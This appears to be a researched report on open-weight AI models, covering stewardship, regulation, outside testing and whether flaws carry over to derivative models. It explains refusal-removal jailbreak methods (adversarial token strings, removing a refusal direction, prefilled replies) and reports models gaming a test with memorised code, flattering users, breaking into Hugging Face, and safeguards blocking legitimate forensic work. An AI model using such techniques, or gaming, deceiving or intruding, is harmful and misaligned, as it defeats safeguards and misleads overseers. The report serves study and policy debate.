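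His reply is most convincing for the largest models, which few people can run without renting hardware, and much weaker for models small enough to run on a laptop. A ban would also be least likely to deter the determined attackers that testing is meant to stop.

MacCarthy would require foreign developers to have their models tested before entering the American market, which he thinks would also give the United States leverage in talks with China. Amodei agrees that testing has to be global to be effective. He thinks some cooperation with China on preventing biological weapons is possible, because it is in China's interest too. DeepSeek's policy is modest evidence for this, since the Chinese company has decided that some weights may be too dangerous to publish, although it could reverse that decision.

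### Cost, and whether the last stage ever comes

Safety rules can protect large companies from competition. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says that many people hold their views on AI safety sincerely, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Amodei's exemption for less capable models would cover most universities and small firms, but not a start-up such as Moonshot, whose models come close to the frontier. The largest companies have most reason to fear competitors of this kind.

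Staged access may cost such a company more than the tests do. It would have to run servers, vet applicants and watch for misuse, perhaps for months, before publishing files that others can run at their own expense. Özcan and colleagues accept that this requires continuing investment, and say that developers committed to openness should be prepared to make it. Staged access would be easier for companies that already sell hosted access, such as Thinking Machines, whose Tinker service provides the hosted fine-tuning that the company recommends as a stage.

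A developer that earns money from hosted access also has a reason to keep finding the evidence for release insufficient. Thinking Machines says a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve, but sets no date to reassess it. The Manhattan Institute's proposal is firmer because it ties antitrust protection to a predictable release schedule. The institute notes that the leading laboratories do not open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. If an older model is weaker than open models already in circulation, publishing it adds little danger, so its developer probably has commercial reasons for keeping it closed.

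### Delay and prohibition

People who want testing first disagree about what should follow. Thinking Machines and DeepSeek propose to hold back some of their own models, and neither company's policy binds anyone else. Amodei wants governments to require tests but opposes banning open weights as a category. MacCarthy also calls a general ban a terrible idea, but would outlaw individual models that fail. Özcan and colleagues say developers must not release a model at all if they cannot do so safely.

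Hardly anyone in this debate openly defends a general ban. In August 2026 Astral Codex Ten could not identify anyone who admitted to leading a campaign for one, and found most AI safety organisations quietly neutral. But a policy of delaying release may eventually become a ban. If open models keep improving and nobody finds a way to make their safeguards permanent, a rule against publishing dangerous models could cover every open model near the frontier.

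Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten would rather wait to restrict open releases, because he expects small disasters to come before large ones. He argues that AI will make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes him a thousand times as effective, and that an attack that kills two people would be enough to make governments act. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack may happen in between. He does not discuss the problem that a ban passed after the first attack can stop the next release but can't remove the model the attacker used, or its derivatives, from other people's computers.

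## The view that open weights need full documentation and lasting upkeep

Some supporters of openness think that publishing weights alone does not make a developer accountable. Outsiders who have only the weights often cannot find the cause of a fault such as the hospital model's confusion of micrograms with milligrams, so these supporters want the training data and code released as well. The hospital also needs an organisation that will take its report, publish a correction and warn everyone else who built on the model. Several projects now publish nearly everything about how they trained their models, but they promise much less about maintaining them after release.

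### What outsiders need besides the weights

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), published on the same day as Nvidia's open letter, agrees that open weights let people adapt models and depend less on any one provider. It argues that researchers also need the data, code, evaluations and checkpoints to test safety claims without "relying solely on a developer's assurances".

Someone with both the training data and the checkpoints could find when the hospital's model began to confuse the two units, and what data it had been trained on just before. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities did a similar study with Olmo 3, Ai2's main language model. They used its training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make a model's progress look greater than it is.

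Poor documentation also makes it hard to learn which safeguards work. Some developers try to stop a model from learning dangerous biology by filtering its pretraining data. Casper and colleagues report that this worked well in several studies but was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They find the difference hard to explain because model cards, the fact sheets that accompany models, often omit how much data the developer removed. A company that builds on a filtered model may therefore not know whether the filtering was effective.

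The Open Source Initiative asks for somewhat less than Ai2 does. It accepts a description of the data in place of the data itself, as long as the description is detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The European Open Source AI Index, or OSAI Index, grades models on whether they have, among other things, a peer-reviewed paper, a standard model card and a datasheet describing the data. A model can do well on all of these even if nobody answers a flaw report about it a year later.

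### Who runs and pays for the projects

Ai2 is a nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. Its main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions. In March 2026 the Seattle news site GeekWire, citing people with knowledge of the situation, reported that the fund was replacing Ai2's general annual funding with grants for particular proposals, and would probably favour applications of AI over building open models. The fund replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that it was still developing its own strategy.

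Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left that month. Microsoft then hired him and several colleagues, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led Olmo. The chair of Ai2's board, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Two months later the board was still looking for a permanent successor to Farhadi. Ai2 is also part of a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for science, funded about equally by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia.

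EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord and became a nonprofit institute in 2023, with Hugging Face and Stability AI among its backers. That year it released Pythia, a suite of models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. Each came with 154 checkpoints so that researchers could compare how large and small models learn.

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL develop Apertus as a public project with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner. EPFL's launch statement, *Apertus*, lists the materials released with the weights, including source code, documentation and intermediate checkpoints. The Open Source Initiative is a nonprofit that sets definitions but maintains no models, and it relies heavily on sponsorship from technology companies.

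### What a steward would do

A steward would give each version of the weights its own number, so that the hospital could tell whether it had the faulty one. It would publish a change log listing what each version fixes and what it might break. It would take flaw reports, check them and pass them to other developers whose models might share the fault. It would warn downstream developers directly about serious faults, and announce well in advance when support for a version would end.

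Most of these duties appear in some form in Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting site GitHub. The participants wanted guidance for downstream developers, channels for reporting incidents and policies for decommissioning models. They also warned that when so many companies are involved in one system, each may assume another is responsible.

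The three fully open families do some of this work:

| Duty | Olmo | Apertus | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number versions | Yes | Yes; 1.5 is current and 2.0 is in training | Yes; the original suite is now "v0" |
| Explain changes | Technical reports, data and code | Documentation and release announcements | A dated change log |
| Receive reports | Contact address and public issue pages | Contact point, including for data-removal requests | Public issue pages |
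| Warn downstream developers | General newsletter | General newsletter; users must check the model page | Users must watch the project page |
| Announce the end of support | No date apparent | No date apparent | No date apparent |

Pythia provides perhaps the clearest example of a correction. EleutherAI found inconsistencies in how it had trained the first models, retrained the whole suite, and released the new version in April 2023. It kept the old models available so that researchers who had experimented on them could repeat their work. The steward of a model used in medicine would want people to stop using a faulty version, but it should also keep the old files, clearly marked, so that others can investigate what went wrong.

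All three projects are weakest at warning users. Ai2's August 2026 newsletter covers a storage agreement, research tools and a maritime assistant, among other things, but no flaws in its models. Someone who subscribed to hear about flaws would have to read a lot of other news and could not be sure the newsletter would report them. By contrast, a company such as OpenAI has its customers' addresses and can write to them months before it retires a model.

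The Apertus project has a more specific plan for one kind of fault, the disclosure of personal data. If someone asks the developers to delete information about her, they cannot simply find it in the weights and erase it. They plan to publish a file of hashes, which are short codes calculated from the text that people want removed. A hospital could then filter out any of the model's output that matches a hash. A thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Apertus*, quotes the project's advice to download this file every six months.

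A hospital that followed the advice could still reveal the woman's details for nearly half a year after her request, and one that never downloaded the file would keep revealing them. The model card for the original large model, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, states that "no output filter is provided" at present and tells users to check back regularly. The project deserves credit for planning how a correction might reach existing copies, but the plan can't protect anyone until the project publishes a filter.

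### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU already has a legal category for organisations that maintain open software. Its Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, sets security rules for digital products, with the heaviest duties on manufacturers and lighter ones on "open-source software stewards". A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial activities and ensures their viability. Software foundations are the obvious examples.

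A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must also cooperate with the authorities that supervise the market. To the extent that it takes part in development, it must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. If a severe incident affects the systems it provides for development, it must report the incident and inform affected users. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, while the article that sets out stewards' duties applies from 11 December 2027. Authorities cannot fine stewards for breaking these rules.

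Under the Act, manufacturers must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years and tell buyers when that support ends, but stewards have no equivalent duty. Stewards will probably still receive more flaw reports because of the Act, since a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must tell whoever maintains it.

A steward of model weights may well fall outside this category. The Act defines software as computer code, and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared. Weights are numbers that code uses, and they have no source code in the ordinary sense. But the Act expressly provides for some AI systems, so a product containing a model can fall within it. A fully open project has a stronger claim to be a steward, since its training code and data are the closest thing a model has to source code. Apertus, one such project, also allows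 commercial use, and the institutions behind it are legal persons. A research suite such as Pythia fits less well.

Even if the category covers weights, it concerns only security. A hidden trigger that makes a coding assistant reveal passwords could count as a vulnerability, because an attacker can exploit it. The dosage error probably wouldn't count, although it might hurt more people. The AI Act, a separate EU law, has its own documentation rules for developers of general-purpose models. Supporters of stewardship can use the Cyber Resilience Act as a model for the role they want, but they can't rely on it to create a role that covers every kind of flaw.

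### The hosting platform as a steward

Hugging Face could do some of this work better than the developers. It could put a warning on the faulty model's page, notify people who have published derivatives there, and keep old versions available for investigators. It could not reach a modified copy on a hospital's private server, but it could write to the account that downloaded the original. Partnership on AI counts hosting services among the participants policymakers often overlook, and gives them the job of moderating the models they host.

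Developers already depend on Hugging Face. In August 2026 it agreed to roughly triple Ai2's storage, to nearly two petabytes, and to exempt Ai2's files from the usual limits on download traffic. Ai2 needs the space because it publishes datasets and many checkpoints as well as finished weights. If Hugging Face withdrew this support, Ai2's models would stay open in principle but become much harder to obtain.

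On 3 September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) said the site had more than 3 million models and 18 million users. He promised that the site would remain open to models "from every model builder", that developers could choose their own hardware and cloud services, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips to build on the site or deploy through it.

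Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had been wary of such ties. Lilly (2026) reports in *It's Official* that Delangue turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Huang writes that Delangue approached him about the sale.

The promises do not rule out subtler favouritism. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that social media commenters worried models on the site could run fastest on Nvidia's hardware. Rival chipmakers might also become less willing to rely on a competitor's platform. The deal still needed regulators' approval, which the newspaper expected to be harder to get in Europe than in the United States.

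Hardware neutrality also doesn't guarantee good stewardship. Huang writes that Nvidia can help improve the platform's reliability, safety and model evaluation, but he makes no specific commitment to pass on flaw reports, warn the makers of derivatives or keep old versions available. He doesn't propose an independent body to check that Nvidia keeps its promises either. This matters because Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the site, so it would have to decide how prominently to warn people about faults in its own work.

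The purchase could still help, because warning systems and storage cost money and Nvidia has far more of it than a foundation or university. But Nvidia would then own the site that distributes Ai2's models while also paying for part of Ai2's research and selling the chips on which much of that research runs. Supporters of stewardship who want to avoid depending on a single company have reason to be uncomfortable with this, however well Nvidia behaves.

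### What full openness costs

Fully open models usually trail the strongest open-weight ones. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has had more than four million downloads and some practical uses, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. The project claims only that Apertus is competitive with leading open models of the same size. Its largest original version has 70 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as Inkling. A hospital choosing between the two may reasonably prefer the model that makes fewer mistakes, even if outsiders are less able to explain them.

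Ai2's interim chief executive, Peter Clark, says a project can "be open and still operate at the frontier". Hilf's remarks about cost suggest otherwise, at least for the largest models. The fully open models from Abu Dhabi show that a well-funded institute can publish its data and code at considerable scale, but they aren't evidence that a nonprofit can keep up with companies that spend billions of dollars a year.

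Another reply is that a model needn't be the strongest to be useful for research. Ai2 designed Olmicro so that researchers could follow how abilities develop across model sizes, as Pythia let them do before language models changed so much. This reply is a good defence of small open models as scientific instruments, but it only partly answers the hospital's problem, because the cause of a fault in a small model may not explain a similar fault in one several hundred times larger.

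The Apertus team also stresses independence. Its co-leader Imanol Schlag argues that access to foreign AI is not guaranteed, and Blick's *Apertus 2.0* cites Anthropic blocking access to Claude in June because of US export controls. This is a strong argument for having weights on one's own machines but a weaker one for full documentation, because a downloaded copy of a poorly documented model would also have kept working.

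A model can become less open after release if its training data is taken down. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which included a set of pirated books called Books3. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got the site hosting Books3 to remove it, so researchers could no longer get all of Pythia's data from its original source. Other copies remained, and the books' writers could not recall them, just as a developer cannot recall released weights.

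EleutherAI responded with the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text that it released with partners in 2025. They trained two 7-billion-weight models on it and reported results comparable to Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 at that size. The approach works, but those Llama models date from 2023, so the new models were already well behind.

The Apertus team trained on public web data but honored websites' opt-out requests, including those made after their pages were collected, and removed personal data before training. Derivatives therefore start without this material, though requests that arrive after training still depend on the output filter. The Open Source Initiative's compromise is to describe the data without publishing all of it. This avoids some legal trouble but leaves outsiders unable to search for the documents that caused a fault.

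Documentation also becomes less complete as people adapt a model. The hospital cannot publish the patient transcripts it used for fine-tuning. If the dosage error came from those transcripts, even perfect documentation of the base model would only help investigators rule out other causes. The hospital would need its own records and someone responsible for them.

Upkeep can also be hard to sustain, because foundations and governments tend to pay for new projects, and people who maintain a model may leave when priorities change. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, a departing leader of Olmo's later training stages writes that after Olmo 3 he "never got a big post-training project off the ground". Ai2 still published new open training software in October 2026 and Olmicro the following month, but new releases don't guarantee that anyone will maintain the old ones.

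Supporters can fairly reply that much of stewardship is cheap. Version numbers, a mailing list for serious flaws and a published end date for support cost almost nothing compared with training a large model. Producing a corrected version is expensive, particularly if the developer has to train again. A small nonprofit could promise the cheap measures for several years and say openly that it may not be able to afford a repair. A large company could promise repairs too, though it may still change course, as Meta did when it turned away from Llama. Even a warning without a repair would help the hospital, because it could stop using the model for prescriptions that day.

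## Whether outside access to weights finds problems that developers miss

Supporters of open release expect outsiders who hold the weights to find faults like the hospital's dosage error, and so make developers more accountable. For that to happen, someone has to find the fault, publish it in a form that others can check, get it fixed, and make the developer explain what went wrong or face some consequence. Published weights have clearly helped researchers find faults and check each other's results. There is much less evidence that the faults get fixed or that developers are held accountable.

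### Faults that researchers found inside the weights

The best examples are from 2023 and 2024, when researchers with open weights found that refusal training is shallow. Thinking Machines lists three of their results and says people know about them "only because researchers could study open weights directly".

In 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that adding a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request can make a model comply. A program finds the string by estimating how changing each token would affect the probability that the model starts to comply, keeping the best change and repeating. The estimate requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot run the search directly on a hosted model. However, some strings found on open models also worked on hosted ones.

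In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while it processes text. They found that activations for harmful and harmless requests differ along roughly a single direction, and that removing this direction mostly stops the model from refusing. If r is the direction, scaled to length one, and x is a vector of activations, the edit replaces x with x − (x·r)r. For example, if x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then x·r is 3 and the edit leaves (0, 4). The same year, Qi and colleagues found that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If someone starts the reply with "Sure, here is", the model will often continue.

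People soon used the second result to make models that refuse almost nothing, through a process called abliteration. CBS News reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face brings up more than 8,000 models. Publishing the weakness therefore warned people about it but also showed them how to exploit it.

Developers have also learned from removing refusals. When Thinking Machines tested Inkling with its refusals trained away, the model gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models did. Such tests inform release decisions, but they don't make refusals harder to remove.

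Researchers needed the weights to make these discoveries, but developers can provide access without publishing them. A developer could let selected outsiders examine a model under controlled conditions, as Thinking Machines proposes. Some research on altering models doesn't require the weights at all. Casper and colleagues note that in several studies, researchers broke safeguards through hosted fine-tuning services. But when researchers rely on a developer's permission, the developer chooses who gets access and can withdraw it. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

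### Faults that need the training data

In October 2026 the security company Irregular published tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes one test in which the model had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorised in training, so good scores partly reflected recall. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular told it not to.

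Irregular could recognise the copied code, but it could not search GLM-5.3's training data to see which other projects in the test appeared there, or how often. Researchers can run this kind of search on a fully open model. The study of paraphrased test questions in Olmo 3 required both the training data and the checkpoints.

Research on data filtering needs the training data even more. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology before training, then tested the resulting models on the subject. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject and used less than 1% as much computing power as training. It also removed many harmless documents. Across several studies, filtering out a whole scientific field seems to work better than filtering out a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxicity.

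Researchers with only the finished weights could not have established this. They might find that a model answers questions about viruses poorly, but they couldn't tell whether the developer had filtered out the relevant documents, the data had never included them, or the model had learned the material but wasn't using it in its answers. Finding out requires training similar models with and without the documents.

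### What SaferAI found without the weights

When GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, came out in June 2026, it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested. The nonprofit SaferAI could have downloaded the weights, but it evaluated the model through Z.ai's hosted service. It tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology useful for both medicine and weapons) and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

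The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks and was only a few months behind the two American models in capability. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

Anyone with an account could have discovered that GLM-5.2 complied with the requests. For this purpose, the hosted service was arguably better to test than a downloaded copy, because a provider can add filters that the copy lacks. Neither the model's training nor any such filter stopped the requests.

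Despite this result, GLM-5.2 seems to refuse some requests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, which implies that it blocked some. CAISI also found that it would help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, but that it seemed harder to jailbreak (prompt into ignoring its restrictions) than other Chinese open-weight models. Refusing every dual-use question wouldn't be ideal either, because many of the people who ask them are doctors or biologists.

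Without Claude's weights, SaferAI could measure how often Claude refused but not the full extent of its hacking ability, which matters if someone later finds a way past the refusals. A tester with the weights could have trained the refusals away and finished the benchmark. Anthropic could also have given SaferAI access to a version that refused less, so publishing the weights was not the only solution.

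Outsiders regularly find jailbreaks in closed models as well. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of prompts that each unlocked many kinds of forbidden answers in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web.

### What a single safety score can hide

When a developer publishes one overall safety score, outsiders can test how informative it is. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) wrote 20 scenarios in each of seven subjects and gave them to five open-weight models. Each scenario had two versions, one asking the model to analyse a harm and the other asking for help causing it. Each model answered every version three times, for a total of 4,200 replies. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how much harmful guidance it contained.

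| Subject | Requests for help that scored 3 or more | Requests for help that scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 1.7% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 3.3% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 0.7% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 9.3% |
| Labour abuse | 49.7% | 5.7% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 21.7% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 56.7% |

The first column averages about 42%, which would mislead anyone concerned with trafficking or surveillance. Individual models varied just as much between subjects. Google's Gemma 3 complied 44% of the time overall, but 8% on trafficking and 93% on surveillance. Meta's Llama 3.3 had the lowest average, 16%, yet it helped with about half of the surveillance requests. Even a score for one subject could mislead. Within labour abuse, the five models never helped to exploit migrants but helped to monitor workers 84.4% of the time, so the average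 would be of little help to a hospital that wanted a model its managers could not use to spy on staff.

The ranking of subjects is more reliable than the exact percentages. With the stricter threshold, the figure for labour abuse falls from about half to less than 6%, below election manipulation. Gemma 3, one of the five models tested, scored the replies, although a second model agreed with about 95% of its verdicts on a sample of 140. Bugaud also tested compressed copies of the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model normally has, so they might behave differently in a finished product.

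Bugaud then ran the scenarios on five closed models through GitHub's Copilot. These models complied far less often. The highest compliance rate for any model in any subject was 40.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.2%. But on average, the models again complied most often with scientific fraud and surveillance, so outsiders could have found the pattern without access to any weights.

The results from the closed models are harder to interpret. Copilot adds its own instructions and filters, and Bugaud could not separate their effects from the models'. For 22 prompts, Copilot returned nothing on three tries, which Bugaud counted as refusals. Filters also rejected so many requests to GPT-5.2 that one subject had four usable pairs of scenarios left out of 20. With the open models, Bugaud knew which weights had produced each reply, and anyone who doubts the results can run the same test on the same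 weights years from now. This is probably the main benefit of access to weights once someone has found a fault and wants to publish it. A hosted product may have changed by the time a second team tries to repeat the test.

### How Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion

Weights can also help people investigate someone else's model. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then had to work out what an automated attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. A later summary from the company, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a figure of about 17,600 recovered actions.

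Hugging Face's staff first sent the log to leading hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked it because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, and that none of the attacker's data or the credentials left its systems. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun this work with open models when the two companies made contact.

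SaferAI had counted it as a weakness that GLM-5.2 would handle attacks, but Hugging Face needed a model that would do so. Both assessments are reasonable, because analysis of attack code can help people respond to a break-in or plan another one.

The incident shows that defenders can need a model that will read malicious code immediately, and that an open one can be good enough. Hugging Face sensibly advises others to choose and check such a model before they need it. But this one case doesn't show that open weights were necessary. A hosted model for vetted defenders might also have worked, although using it would have sent the credentials to another company. Hugging Face also has unusual expertise and plenty of hardware, while a hospital might have neither. Hugging Face did not compare GLM-5.2's conclusions with another model's, so outsiders don't know how many mistakes the analysis contained.

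Hugging Face cautioned that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, mentioned the incident while arguing that there was "no reason" to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. One blocked investigation is a good reason to give investigators better access, but it doesn't show how many attackers the same safeguards had stopped.

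Hugging Face's Clément Delangue argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

### Whether anyone fixes the faults or answers for them

Outsiders have repeatedly tested Z.ai's models, so its record helps show whether developers fix the problems outsiders find. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep published evaluations in which it matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. Graphistry also suggested that Z.ai might have illegally distilled it from American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.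 The Next Web adds that the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer TechCrunch's questions about it.

In August, by contrast, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners would have access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's stated reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Outside criticism may also have contributed, but there is no public evidence that SaferAI's findings influenced the decision.

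Irregular tested the weights that Z.ai released after the delay, using 13 simulated attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, also found that fairly simple techniques could get past the model's safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular and SaferAI used different tests, so their results don't show whether Z.ai made smaller improvements. Z.ai may not consider compliance with hacking requests a fault, given how useful that compliance was to Hugging Face, but it has not publicly argued this.

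The security company Mindgard jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 model with prompts alone, and the model then produced instructions for weapons. Mindgard told CBS News that it had privately alerted Moonshot and heard nothing back. Moonshot did not reply to CBS News either.

The clearest correction after outside testing was to a closed model, GPT-4o, when OpenAI withdrew an update that made it flatter users. The evaluators found the problem without access to the weights. However, a developer's control over a model does not guarantee a fix. Google and xAI can patch the jailbreaks that FAR.AI found, but The Next Web does not report that either has done so.

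An open developer has the same control only until release. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines let four outside organisations examine it for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and attempts to escape human control. They found nothing that would add much to the risk from existing open models. But Thinking Machines chose the testers and summarised the results itself, so this was a weaker check on the company than letting anyone examine the model.

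Outsiders with access to the weights can repair a model without waiting for the developer, though the repair may not survive further fine-tuning. The closest example of an open developer publishing corrected weights is EleutherAI's retraining of Pythia to fix inconsistencies it had found itself. None of the outside findings about Z.ai's or Moonshot's models is known to have led to corrected weights, a fine or a withdrawal. Nvidia's open letter argued that open models allow people to discover vulnerabilities and remedy them. Researchers have discovered vulnerabilities, but the developers they reported them to have mostly not replied.

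## Whether flaws in a base model carry over to its derivatives

A flaw found in a base model matters to the hospital only if the hospital's derivative still has it. It often will, because fine-tuning leaves much of a model's behaviour roughly unchanged. But the evidence varies a good deal by type of flaw, and in the best-known early test, bias in the base model hardly carried over at all.

### Why behaviour carries over

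Fine-tuning is brief and usually proceeds in small steps, so it tends to move the weights only a short way. Over a short distance, a model's output changes almost in proportion to the change in its weights. If f(x, B) is some output of the base model for an input x, such as a score for one word over another, then

f(x, B + D) ≈ f(x, B) + g(x) · D

Here g(x) is the gradient, a list of how fast the output changes as each weight rises. The dot means multiplying each number in g(x) by the matching number in D and adding up the results. Mathematicians call this a first-order approximation.

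In the toy model, B = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) and the hospital's change is D = (0.1, 0, −0.1). The model writes "milligrams" whenever a certain score is above zero. For a transcript in which the doctor says "micrograms", the base model's score is 1.2 and the gradient is (0.2, −5, 0.1). Then g(x) · D is 0.02 + 0 − 0.01, or 0.01. The derivative model's score is 1.21, so it still writes the wrong unit.

Suppose another score determines whether the note begins with a heading. The base model's score is −0.5, so it leaves the heading out, and the gradient g(x) is (4, 0, −3). Then g(x) · D is 0.4 + 0.3, or 0.7, which raises the score to 0.2, so the derivative includes the heading.

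The two results differ because of what was in the hospital's training data. Every approved note had a heading, so training moved the weights that affect headings. Hardly any transcripts mentioned micrograms, so training didn't move the second weight. If the hospital had included a few hundred correct microgram doses, training might have raised that weight by 0.3, which would have lowered the first score to about −0.3 and removed the fault, even if nobody at the hospital knew the base model had it.

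The approximation gets worse as D gets larger. Real models also use the same weights for many behaviours, so training on one subject can change what a model does on another. The approximation is still a good reason to expect derivatives to inherit a base model's flaws by default.

### Unsafe files

Some flaws in published models come from how the model is stored or built rather than from what it learned. Many older models are stored in pickle, a Python file format that can hold instructions as well as numbers, and a computer may carry out those instructions when it opens the file. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged for this and similar problems, including unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model and malicious behaviour built into the layout of its calculations.

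Only 136 of the flagged models, or 0.8%, had any fine-tuned children. Together they had 419 children, about half of them from four models, including medalpaca-7b, a medical language model with 32. The scanners also flagged 43 of the 419 children. Of the 3,765 flagged models that had a listed parent, only 57 had a flagged parent, so most flagged models probably didn't get their problem from a parent.

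These figures are probably too low, because they rely on uploaders to declare which model they started from and because scanners miss some flaws. Nguyen and colleagues examined one flagged model, a popular one that classifies comments as positive or negative, and found that nobody had scanned most of the 24 models derived from it. Only four had switched to safetensors, a format that holds numbers and no instructions. The rest had kept the older format, and several set off warnings.

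A derivative inherits the danger of an unsafe pickle file in a weaker sense than it inherits a dosage error. If a developer fine-tunes a model from such a file, the danger comes when they first open it on their own machine. Saving the fine-tuned weights creates a new file, which need not contain the old instructions, so the derivative may have inherited only a risky format. Someone who opens the old file in an isolated environment can convert it to safetensors without changing any weights, so the conversion would not correct a dosage error.

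Direct use of the flagged models was far more common than fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of them in the code of 5,040 public projects on GitHub. They examined a smaller set of projects in detail and found 533 places where the code loaded a flagged file in a risky way. In 261 of these, the developer had omitted or switched off a protection that the software offered. In the other 272, the loading function had no such protection.

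Many projects rely on the same few loading functions, so their maintainers could protect a lot of users by making the safe setting the default. Anyone who updated the software would be protected, whichever model or derivative they were using, but no similar central change can fix a flaw in the weights.

### Learned bias

Researchers have studied social bias more than any other learned flaw, partly because it is easy to measure before and after fine-tuning. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether bias in a pretrained model predicts bias in its derivatives. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model by today's standards, for two tasks, identifying people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and spotting toxic comments on Wikipedia.

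"Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need" (2022) varied the bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning it, by adding random noise to its weights, applying a debiasing technique, or skipping pretraining altogether. These changes made little difference to the derivatives. However much bias was removed from the base model, an occupation classifier built on it was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Even the version with no pretraining had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

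Steed and colleagues found that the fine-tuning data explained much more of the classifier's bias than the base model did. A large cut in the base model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio of the classifier's accuracy on women to its accuracy on men, while a 10% rise in the share of women's biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% change. But balancing the numbers of men and women in the data, based on pronouns, barely changed the bias, so this fix was evidently too crude.

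This result conflicts less with the first-order account than it seems to. The researchers trained the model on hundreds of thousands of biographies labelled by occupation, so the training acted directly on the behaviour they were measuring. When a hospital trains a model on a few thousand consultation notes, the model's associations between women and particular jobs change much less.

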